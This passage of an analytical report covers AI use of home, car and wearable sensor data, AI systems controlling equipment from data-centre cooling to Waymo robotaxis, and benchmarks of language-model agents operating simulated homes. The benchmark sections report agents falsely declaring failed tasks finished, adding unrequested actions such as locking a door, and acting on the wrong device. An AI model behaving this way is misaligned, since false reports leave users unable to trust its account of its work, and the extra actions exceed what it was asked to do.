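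That report travels without encryption, even on a password-protected network. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) explains that a nearby receiver can capture it without access to either device. Researchers have used the reports to identify people, recognise gestures and locate users, according to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025). *Path to Diversity* (2026), a primer on Wi-Fi sensing, also cites studies on counting crowds and recovering passwords typed at payment terminals.

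Identifying a person is harder than detecting one, because the system needs an earlier recording of each person it must recognise. It also gets harder as more people pass. Suppose a system always recognises one resident of an apartment block and mistakes other people for her 1% of the time. If she makes 4 of the 1,000 daily trips through the lobby, the system will report her about 14 times a day, and about 10 of those reports will be wrong. In a home with four occupants, the same error rate would hardly matter.

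A new standard, IEEE 802.11bf, should make Wi-Fi sensing more common. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which maintains the Wi-Fi standards, published it on 26 September 2025. *IEEE 802.11bf*, by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, lists detecting a user's presence and monitoring the surroundings among its intended uses. The standard covers the usual Wi-Fi bands and frequencies above 45 GHz, according to IEEE (2025). At 60 GHz the waves are only 5 mm long, which helps in measuring small movements. The unencrypted reports predate the new standard, so avoiding 802.11bf products does not prevent eavesdropping that uses those reports.

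### Watches and fitness bands

A watch measures things like pulse and movement, but its owner may want to know about sleep or the risk of diabetes. Google trained a model called SensorFM on records from five million people to help infer these from the sensor data. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, hid parts of each record and trained the model to fill them in, which requires no medical labels. They report more than a trillion minutes of training data, but elsewhere they give the total as two billion hours, which is only 120 billion minutes.

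The researchers then fitted a simple predictor to SensorFM's output for each of 35 tasks, using data from 13,985 other people. SensorFM beat predictors built on hand-designed measurements in 34 of the 35 tasks. It beat predictors that used only demographic facts, such as age, in 24 of 30. In the other six, demographic facts worked at least as well as the watch data. This is less surprising because some of these tasks involved predicting heart-risk scores that doctors calculate partly from age.

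SensorFM is more precise at filling gaps. When the researchers removed an hour from a day's record, its estimate of the day's steps was still 99.7% accurate. Narayanswamy and colleagues say its health predictions are for screening rather than diagnosis. Four clinicians rated health summaries based on the predictions about as highly as summaries based on the patients' actual conditions, but rating written advice is a weaker test than checking each prediction.

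SensorFM's input is one reading per minute, which loses the variation between heartbeats and any movement shorter than a second. A fall detector therefore needs motion data sampled more often, and normally runs on the watch itself. Coarser data may be better for tracking slower changes in health. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on behavioural measurements from 162,000 people, and argue that such measurements are often more informative than raw signals because they match the pace at which health changes. Their model did particularly well on sleep, and adding raw sensor data improved it further.

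A huge model may not always be necessary. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that large pretrained models performed strongly on wearable data, but carefully tuned older statistical methods remained highly competitive.

### Cars

General Motors (GM) recorded the location of some customers' cars every three seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in that time, so the points are close enough together to trace its route on a street map. National Law Review's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers’ Data* reports that the states that later sued GM alleged it recorded from when the driver turned the car on until they turned it off. The last point of each trip therefore shows where the car was parked. A few weeks of these points would usually reveal the driver's home and workplace, and may also show visits to a hospital.

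GM also logged hard braking, sharp cornering, speeding, seat-belt use and late-night trips. Although these events are easy to record, they are hard to interpret. A driver may brake hard through carelessness or because a child has run into the road, and a nurse on night shifts has to drive late. The vehicle identification number links the data to a car and its owner, who may not have been driving.

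### Combining readings

A low meter reading is weak evidence that a home is empty, since the occupants may be asleep. Other devices can add to it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a home is empty, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a low meter reading is 3 times as likely in an empty home as in an occupied one, a lack of indoor motion 5 times as likely, and an absent car 4 times as likely. If the three clues are independent, the odds become

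(1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 5 × 4 = 15,

or about a 94% chance that the home is empty. The meter alone would raise the chance to only 43%.

The 94% figure is too high because it assumes the clues are independent. Sleeping people use little power and don't walk around, so at night the first two clues are partly the same evidence counted twice. An agent with access to the home's history could allow for this by comparing the readings with those from an ordinary night. Sevinç and colleagues propose a design that stores this history, including past incidents, seasonal patterns and each device's normal behaviour.

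One obstacle is that different companies hold the data. The utility has the meter readings, the carmaker has the routes and the smartwatch maker has the heart rates, often in incompatible formats. Schuetz and colleagues note that the largest wearable datasets are proprietary. SensorFM's training data came only from Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices, and Google's researchers warn that the model may not work as well with other makers' products.

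Poor calibration is harder to notice than random noise. If a thermistor sits above a warm circuit board and reads 2 °C too high, averaging a thousand readings will remove the random noise but not the 2 °C error. An agent relying on those readings would keep cooling a room that was already comfortable. A sensor can also fail by repeating its last value, which looks just like a steady temperature.

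Nanjundamurthy and colleagues found similar problems in UK-DALE, a widely used set of British household data. One house had no instrument on any washing appliance. In another, the refrigerator was recorded as using 3.13 kWh a month, against 22.6 kWh for one in a better-instrumented house. In a third, where instruments covered less than half of the electricity, the questionnaire appeared to make the software's estimates worse. When the researchers compared only the appliances with plausible measurements, the questionnaire improved the estimates in all nine months.

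People can also feed in false readings on purpose, for example through an MQTT broker that has no password. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) cites research on forging the Wi-Fi reports to manipulate network traffic, and a motion detector that relied on the same reports would presumably be vulnerable too. Checking one sensor against another helps, as long as the attacker doesn't control both. If a tank's level is rising while the flow meter shows no water going in, at least one of the readings is wrong.

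### The dispute over drivers' data

Some uses of sensor data raise few objections. A pump with a worn bearing vibrates differently and may draw more current, so software can warn the owner before it fails, and the data reveals little about anyone. The data used for home energy advice reveals more about people, and the benefit is fairly small. Among the Irish homes that used more electricity for washing than similar homes, the extra electricity typically cost about €43 a year. Fall detection can matter far more to someone who lives alone, but a camera that can detect a fall also records everything else that happens in the room.

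GM presented its Smart Driver feature as a way for customers to improve their driving. It then sold their data to brokers, including LexisNexis and Verisk, and insurers used the data to set prices or refuse cover. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM had enrolled customers through a confusing process and had not clearly disclosed the sales. The agency quoted a customer who had expected OnStar, GM's connected-car service, to track the car and then found that insurance cost more.

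The state attorneys general alleged that GM sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. National Law Review puts the alleged revenue from the sales at over $20 million, or about $2 a driver. Engadget's *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million* reports that dealers allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling customers and sometimes accepted the terms on their behalf. The states also alleged that GM told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they were not enrolled.

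GM (2025) said it had created Smart Driver to promote safer driving and had ended the program because of customer feedback. Insurers defend tracking in general by arguing that careful drivers pay less, according to *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Allegations it Violated Drivers' Privacy* (Rajkovic, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for tracking drivers who knowingly agree to it, but it does not justify selling the data of people who had not agreed or did not know they were enrolled.

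The FTC's final order of January 2026 bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with some exceptions such as emergencies. In October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, on top of $12.75 million to California in May. The settlement with the states lets GM share data with insurers if drivers consent after a warning that sharing may affect their rates, according to Sheppard's *GM’s $220 Million Multistate Privacy Settlement Follows FTC And California Actions* (2026).

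### Who can obtain the data

A device's maker and the company that runs the platform it connects to can usually obtain its data. Buyers such as insurers may get it through brokers, and authorities may get it under data-access laws. Within the home, whoever holds the administrator's account can often look up when everyone else came and went. A neighbour with a suitable receiver may be able to infer this from the home's Wi-Fi signals without an account.

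A company typically collects data continuously from millions of customers, stores it for years and can compare one household with the rest. EDF, for example, can estimate appliance use across France because it has the meter data for all those homes. An AI model works only with readings from the accounts that the owner has connected, for example through Google's Home MCP, so it may learn a great deal about that household but nothing about its neighbors.

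An agent can combine data that different companies hold separately. If an owner connects it to the home platform, the car and the watch, it can work out in a few minutes who slept badly, who left early and where they went. Shivam points out that a useful home agent may need to know what happened earlier and which routines are normal, so making it more useful also exposes more of the household's life.

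If the model runs in the cloud, its provider also receives the readings, and the provider's policies determine how long it keeps the conversation and who can read it. The owner can stop new readings from reaching the agent by disconnecting it at any time, but getting back copies already sent is much harder. Under its settlement with the states, for example, GM must ask the companies that received drivers' data to delete it. Before sharing more data with any of them, GM must get written confirmation of the deletion or a legal reason for keeping the data.

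## What physical equipment do AI systems already run?

When an AI system works out that a home is empty, a person or a program must still act on that, for example by turning down the heating. AI systems can have three levels of authority over equipment. With advice, the AI recommends a change and a person decides whether to make it. With target-setting, a form of supervisory control, it chooses set points or schedules within fixed limits. With direct command, it operates the valve, lamp or brake itself.

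An AI system with more authority isn't always more dangerous. For example, an assistant that directly controls a lamp can do less harm than one that gives bad advice to the operator of a chemical plant.

| System | Authority | What it senses | What it commands | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data-centre cooling, 2016 | Advice | Cooling plant sensors | Nothing | Operators ignore the advice |
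| Google data-centre cooling, 2018 | Target-setting | Thousands of sensors, every five minutes | Settings of cooling equipment | On-site rules take over |
| Distillation column at ENEOS Materials | Direct command | Plant sensors, including liquid level | Valves | None described in the 2023 announcement |
| Green Light traffic advice | Advice | Driving patterns from Google Maps | Nothing | The existing timing plan stays |
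| InSync traffic signals | Direct command | Waiting vehicles, mainly by camera | Which direction gets a green light | The controller's stored plan |
| Nest home thermostat | Target-setting | Temperature and whether anyone is home | Heating and cooling targets | The owner changes the target |
| Alexa+ and Gemini for Home | Direct command, usually on request | Speech and the state of devices | Lamps, thermostats, appliances | Wall switches and apps |
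| Waymo robotaxis | Direct command | Cameras, radar and laser scanners | Steering, brakes and motor | The car stops, and remote staff can help |

Only Alexa+ and Gemini for Home use a general-purpose language model to decide what to do. The others are each built for one kind of job.

### Cooling in Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers (large refrigeration machines) have to remove. This cooling equipment has billions of possible combinations of settings, and the cheapest one changes with the weather and the workload.

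In 2016 Google began using machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to recommend cooling settings. Google (2016) reported that this had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage operators had to carry out the recommendations by hand, which they found took too much work, though they learned some useful habits from them, such as spreading the load across more machines.

Google therefore let the AI make the changes itself, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, a cloud service collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions that it has low confidence in or that break the operators' safety rules, then picks the remaining action predicted to use the least energy.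 The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

A conventional control system still checks and carries out every instruction from the AI, so this is closer to target-setting than to what Google calls direct control. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system switches gradually to a neutral state to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can return to the old rules at any time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the AI was by then managing several data centres.

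Gamble and Gao report an average saving of about 30% in the energy needed for each unit of cooling, up from 12% when the AI first took control. Google measured this itself against the sites' past performance, so some of the saving could have come from mild weather or a new chiller.

Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to learning from more data, but part of it could come from how they measured savings. Their graph shows an average over the previous twelve months. If that average included months before the AI took over, it would rise even if the AI never improved. For example, a system that always saved 30% would show a saving of 15% after six months and 30% after twelve.

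The saving also applies only to cooling. If a data centre uses 100 units of electricity for its computers, 8 for cooling and 4 for everything else, cutting the cooling by 30% saves 2.4 of its 112 units, or about 2%. At Google's scale, that is still a lot of electricity, but the company's demand rose 37% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

It is unclear how many of Google's data centres the AI cools today. Trellis reports that Google's data centres use 83% less "overhead" energy (energy for anything but computing) than the industry average. Google attributes this to its work on custom chips and computing equipment.

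Other companies now sell AI cooling and report double-digit savings. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that these figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites. It says Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms, and that researchers often report how well a model predicts a data centre's workload without calculating how much energy the prediction saves.

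### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates a mixture of liquids by boiling it. The parts that boil easily rise to the top as vapour, and the rest sinks. At a Japanese chemical plant then owned by JSR, operators had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible from elsewhere in the plant. Conventional controllers, including PID controllers, could not do this because the heat supply varied, so experienced operators adjusted the valves by hand.

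In January 2022, an AI took control of the valves for 35 days. The control company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm in 2018. Yokogawa (2022) says the algorithm needs only a limited number of practice runs, even though it handles many sensors and valves. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the test, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

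The algorithm uses reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours actions that score well. The designers choose the scoring rule. For this column, they might award points for using waste heat and subtract points for impure product or a liquid level outside the safe range. If they left the liquid level out of the score, the AI might flood the column to use more heat. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calls the design of the scoring rule the key to reinforcement learning.

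ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the AI permanently in March 2023 after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) described this as the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on IoT Analytics' survey of public information. The AI coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and the same model kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown.

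Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials say the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and eliminated batches that missed the product specification. The 40% figure covers only the steam previously needed to maintain the liquid level. The two companies made the measurement themselves, and one of them sells the AI.

Still, a year of steady operation is stronger evidence than a short trial or a simulation. The column had no working automatic controller, so the AI did not have to outperform a well-tuned one to be useful. ENEOS Materials also wanted the AI because the experienced staff who keep such plants safe are retiring.

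### Traffic signals

Google's Green Light only advises cities on the timing of traffic signals. It uses driving patterns from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction, then suggests changes such as giving one road a few more seconds of green. A city engineer decides whether to make each change, so a bad suggestion has no effect if the engineer spots it. The city needs no new cameras or road sensors. When Google announced the service more widely in 2023, it said early results pointed to as much as 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions at junctions.

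Those were Google's own estimates, and "as much as" describes the best case rather than the average. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists Green Light among nine products that together cut emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025. Google calculated each product's share separately and added them up. The nine include two route-planning features, so some savings may overlap if a driver follows a fuel-efficient route through a junction that Green Light helped retime.

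Adaptive traffic signals go further by changing the lights without human approval. InSync, an American system, uses cameras to detect waiting vehicles and decides which direction gets the next green light. It combines computer vision with rules for choosing the best sequence, rather than learning to control traffic from scratch as a reinforcement-learning system might. The conventional controller in the roadside cabinet still operates the lamps, and separate equipment prevents conflicting directions from getting a green light at the same time.

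Researchers at Virginia's transport department, which did not make InSync, evaluated the traffic-signal system on 13 roads in the state. Traffic on the main road usually improved unless the road was already too full or had good signal timing plans. Drivers on side streets generally waited longer, but total delay usually fell. Crashes at 47 junctions fell by about 17%, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in crashes that injured or killed someone.

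A city that measured only travel time on the main road would have missed the longer waits on the side streets. The result also shows how much the gain from adaptive signals depends on the timing plans they replace. A city that has not updated its plans for ten years can gain a lot from adaptive signals, but it might get much of the same benefit by paying an engineer to update the plans.

### Heating and cooling in buildings

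Google's Nest thermostat learns when people are usually at home and lowers the heating when they are out. Google says in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that it uses machine learning to automate these energy savings. The thermostat sets target temperatures within limits the owner controls, and the owner can override it at any time.

The consultancy Cadmus studied Nest thermostats for an electricity and gas company in Indiana about a decade ago. In homes that had used a manual thermostat, a Nest cut gas use for heating by about 12.5%, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cut it by about 5%. For cooling, the Nest saved about 14% and the programmable thermostat about 13%. Learning the household's habits therefore seems to have helped with heating but added almost nothing for cooling.

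In larger buildings, AI can set the temperature of chilled water and the number of chillers running, much as it does in a data centre. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tested reinforcement learning at two commercial sites and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with Trane's existing control rules. These savings are far below the 40% Google reported, but the baseline is clearer. The companies ran the test themselves, although Trane had little reason to make its own rules look bad.

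The main difficulty is that every building is different. A model trained on one set of chillers may need new data, and sometimes new sensors, before it can run another. Google could spread the cost over huge data centres, but a small office may never save enough to justify it.

### Home assistants

Alexa+ and Gemini for Home control the widest range of equipment and have the least specialised training for it. Amazon began releasing Alexa+ in early 2025, and Google began releasing Gemini for Home later that year. Users of either can say "make it cosy in here" instead of naming a lamp and a brightness.

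The assistant controls a lamp directly but only sets targets for an air conditioner or an oven. Usually someone in the room has just made the request and will notice if the wrong lamp comes on. The distillation column has no such check, and neither does a rule that the assistant sets up to run at night or while everyone is out.

These assistants are better judged by how often they do what the person meant than by energy savings like Google's 30%, since people didn't buy them to save a measured amount of energy. If a household makes 20 requests a day and the assistant gets 95% of them right, there will be about one mistake a day, which is tolerable for lamps but not for door locks. Most public evidence about how often assistants get requests right comes from laboratory benchmarks rather than records from customers' homes.

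The AI at ENEOS Materials can only run its column, whereas a language model can handle requests its designers never expected. That limit is useful in a chemical plant because a specialised controller has a fixed set of readings and commands, so engineers can test it over the conditions they expect. They can train it on a clear numerical goal, but a request for something "cosy" has no such goal. A language model would also be too slow for many industrial control loops.

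### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its software directly controls the steering, brakes and motor. Remote staff can help when a car has a problem. For that reason Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, prefers to call the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

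By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compared their crashes with police records of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo did this comparison itself. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

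Police never hear about some human crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles,

and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The adjustment makes the result look better but does not create it.

The human average includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right baseline for judging whether replacing today's drivers would prevent injuries, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The benchmark also varies a lot between cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than two and a half times as high.

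In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. Its researchers judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, and the 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

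IIHS's injury findings agree with Waymo's, which is good evidence because IIHS had no stake in Waymo's success. But IIHS relied on crash reports that the companies filed and mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's software also changes constantly. Reimer points out that many of the miles in its record came from earlier versions, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the cars on the road now.

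The comparison is of little use for judging freeway driving, because Waymo left freeways out of the human benchmark. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. After several cars drove into construction zones in April and May 2026, it paused those rides, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and changed the software. It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on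 city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

The California DMV has barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall over closed freeway lanes lists eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent fix for this problem, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one car obeyed an officer's directions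 until something briefly blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not count toward its crash rate. That rate treats a car that drives through a group of road workers without hitting anyone the same as one that stayed out of the construction zone. California's ban is therefore consistent with Waymo's good crash record.

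Many of Waymo's known failures happen when temporary instructions override the usual rules of the road, such as when cones close a lane, an officer waves cars through a red light, or a school bus stops with its lights flashing. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses. Federal investigators are now looking into whether the recall's fix worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to The Straits Times.

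A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas if one human driver misunderstands an officer's signal, others may still get it right. Repairs also spread quickly. Waymo finished updating the cars for hand signals on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Which jobs came first, and who checked the results

Most of the industrial jobs that companies handed to AI early had plenty of sensors, a goal that could be expressed as a number, and an older control method to fall back on. Data centre cooling is a good example. A data centre already measures its temperatures and energy use, it usually warms slowly enough for a decision every five minutes, and its old control rules still work. Having the AI only give advice was an easy first step, because Google could see what it recommended before letting it act.

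The distillation column, by contrast, suited AI because its operators had no automatic controller that worked, so even an imperfect AI could save them a lot of routine work. Driving has fewer of these advantages, since a car has to react quickly and shares the road with strangers. Waymo's project began in 2009, and the public could not ride in a driverless car until 2020. Driving presumably attracted developers because of the size of the market.

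Outsiders have checked the claims about Waymo's injury record on city streets, InSync's effect on traffic in Virginia and Nest's savings in Indiana. The evidence for Google's savings from data-centre cooling, Green Light's effect on stops and emissions, and the 40% steam saving at ENEOS Materials comes only from the companies involved. Those claims could still be true. Google pays its own electricity bills, so it has good reason to want a cooling system that works, but it also sells AI and benefits from reporting large savings.

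An outside evaluator could test an AI-run cooling system by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days and using a well-tuned version of the old rules instead. Weather and workload would then affect both sets of days about equally. A city could test adaptive traffic signals the same way, as long as it also measured waits on the side streets. The test would be harder at a chemical plant, where each switch could disturb the product for hours.

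## How reliably do language-model agents operate devices?

Most of the public evidence on this question comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Nearly all the benchmarks for household devices use simulated homes. In a real home, a researcher checking whether an agent had scheduled the dishwasher correctly would have to wait until the scheduled time to see if it ran.

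### How the tests work

Each test takes place in a simulated home with rooms, devices and current settings. The agent receives a request, such as turning off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes, and tools for reading and controlling the devices. When the agent stops, a program compares the home's final state with the requested one. Any sequence of actions that produces the requested state passes.

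Seo and colleagues built many of SimuHome's 600 tasks by choosing the final state first and then producing a request to match it. To pass these, an agent has to reach that state and also look up which devices are in the room before it acts, so a lucky guess doesn't count. For scheduled tasks, the simulator jumps ahead to when the change is due. In other tasks the right response is an explanation, for example that the bedroom has no air purifier. A second language model grades those answers, and it mostly agreed with human graders on a sample of 70.

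Small choices in how a test checks results can change the scores. GPT-4.1 often changed a light's brightness over two or three seconds, but the checking program measured it immediately and recorded a failure. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, the model's score on one group of tasks rose from 44% to 62%.

### One request in a simulated kitchen

*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with 8 to 135 devices. In one task, the user asks the agent to turn on all the kitchen lights that are off and set them to 70% brightness. The agent starts with only a list of rooms and devices. A correct run goes like this:

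| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for lights in the kitchen | Finds three ordinary lights and a combined fan and light |
| 2–5 | Reads each one's state and available commands | All four are off, with brightness set between 16% and 33% |
| 6–13 | Turns on each light and sets its brightness | The simulator confirms eight changes |
| 14 | Tells the user that the lights are on at 70% | The run ends |

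The combined fan and light is harder to operate than the other three devices, which work with a plain "turn on" command. The agent has to address the light separately from the fan, and it learns this only by reading the device's list of commands.

The checking program then compares the home's state before and after the run. It would fail a run that left one light at 33% or switched on a hallway light nobody had mentioned.

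In a typical failure, a user asked an agent to start a bathroom water heater. The agent found the right heater and looked up the command, which required a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature, but it sent only the mode. The simulator rejected the command, and the heater stayed off. When the models worked through tools, missing settings like these made up 23% of the classified errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

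### Impossible requests and schedules

Early results were poor. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on single-device and multi-device commands, including some that the home could not carry out. It checks the commands a model writes but does not simulate a home that changes over time. GPT-4o got 47% of the valid single-device commands right but only 14% of the valid multi-device requests. It scored 0% on multi-device requests in which every command was impossible. It rejected many of the individual commands, but a request counted as a success only if the model handled every part correctly. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the score on these requests to 62%, so GPT-4o had probably failed partly because it didn't know what kind of answer the test expected.

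SimuHome has impossible requests of three kinds. The device may not exist, it may already be running at full power, or the times in the request may contradict each other. Of the 18 agents that Seo and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 did best overall:

| Type of request | Success when possible | Success when impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 100% | 94% |
| Work out what "it feels sticky in here" calls for | 80% | 50% |
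| Set a named device to a given value | 86% | 92% |
| Do something at a set time | 60% | 100% |
| Do something when another device finishes | 72% | 92% |
| Coordinate the timing of two or more appliances | 56% | 44% |

Scheduling was the hardest category, and no agent scored above 56% on coordinating appliances. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, GPT-4.1 turned up the one in the living room. It also caught only 12% of the contradictions in requests to do something at a set time, while GPT-5.1 caught all of them. But GPT-5.1 was slower, taking an average of 79 seconds to set a named device, compared with 23 for GPT-4.1.

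Scheduling is hard partly because the agent gets little feedback. In more than 40% of the cases where agents succeeded at setting a named device, they had first sent an invalid command, read the error message and corrected the command. An agent that schedules a command gets no error message if the command later fails.

Seo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 seldom noticed its mistakes on scheduling tasks but could often fix them once alerted. They took 85 tasks that could be completed but that the model had failed. When they prompted it to check its schedule every five minutes, then to inspect the simulated home after the scheduled time, it repaired 7. When it instead received an alert from the simulator that a device was not in the expected state, it repaired 52.

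Newer models had the same weakness in *SMH-Bench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of 13 models, 85.2%, but scored only 64% on automations that run at a set time or when a sensor detects something. Ambiguous requests, such as "the room is too dark", were a problem mainly when the model had to answer in a single response from a written description of the home. Gemini scored 72.7% that way, and 92% when it could query the devices as it worked.

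Agents did worse in bigger homes. Gemini's overall score fell from 90% in the simplest homes to 79% in the most complex one. On requests involving several devices or conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, fell from 81% to 14%. All the tasks at the most complex level use the same 135-device home, so some of the drop may come from quirks of that home.

### Extra commands and false reports of success

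*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, an agent for Samsung's SmartThings platform. IoTGPT splits each request into smaller jobs and stores the commands for each job so it can reuse them. Starting with an empty memory, it completed up to 83.5% of the test tasks. Reusing stored commands raised its accuracy and cut its average response time by about a third. An earlier agent in the same comparison took up to 151 seconds to carry out a single instruction.

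Between 8% and 22% of IoTGPT's results, depending on the underlying model, included a command that was not in the answer key. Told to save energy if nobody was home, the agent turned off the appliances and also locked the door. Some owners would welcome this, as Yu and colleagues point out, but it could lock out someone who had only stepped into the garden. More capable models added more of these extra commands and sometimes scored lower as a result, so a lower score on such a test doesn't always mean that a model is worse at interpreting instructions.

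A false report of success may be worse than a reported failure, because it gives the user a reason not to check. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that span phones, desktop computers and simulated homes, such as reading an appointment on a phone and scheduling a household device around it. The best of five systems completed 12.5% of the tasks, and none completed a task that involved all three environments. In 58% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task finished, and for GPT-5.5 the figure was 75%.

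The 12.5% figure is not a fair estimate of how well these models run a home, because many runs failed on the phone or desktop screen, for instance when the agent could not find the right page of a calendar. The false reports are more relevant, because an agent that clicks "save" and assumes the file exists may also send a command to a lock and assume the door is locked.

### Robot arms, laboratories and LEGO

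*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of equipment. Its benchmark, W2W-Bench, has 11 families of tasks. In one, the agent moves a camera around a partly hidden object to identify it. In others, the agent runs a biology experiment with a pipetting robot, builds LEGO structures with two robot arms, or manages a home adapted from SimuHome.

Many of the paper's environments are simulated, including the robot arms, the laboratory and the home, although its abstract describes real-world components. The health task uses recorded hospital data. Each combination of model and harness had only 10 to 30 cases per task.

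| Model | Harness | Home task, out of 100 | LEGO structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Pi | 99.05 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 92.40 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 93.61 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Pi | 91.15 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hermes | 75.43 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Factory Droid | 45.08 | 0% |

Performance depended heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored less than half as much on the home task with Factory Droid as with Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did best on the home task with Pi but built far more LEGO structures with Codex CLI. Dai and colleagues found that agents using Hermes sometimes failed to set up the future actions a task required, and that errors in requests to the model interrupted some Pi runs. A score therefore measures the whole system, and a company that puts the same model in a different harness can't assume it will get the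 same result.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.05 includes partial credit for results, timing, safety, recovery from faults and running without errors, so it does not mean that the model completed 99% of the home tasks. On a task with no recovery requirement, the result counts for 45 points, safety 25, timing 20 and error-free running 10. An agent could turn the heating on an hour after guests arrive, fail one of two timing checks, and still score 90 by passing everything else.

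Timing was a weak point. Fifteen of the home tasks had timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code met all the timing requirements on 10 of these tasks, the best result that Dai and colleagues report, and GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI did so on 8. In many of the failures, the agent submitted a schedule, but the device was in the wrong state at the scheduled time or the room had not reached its target by the deadline.

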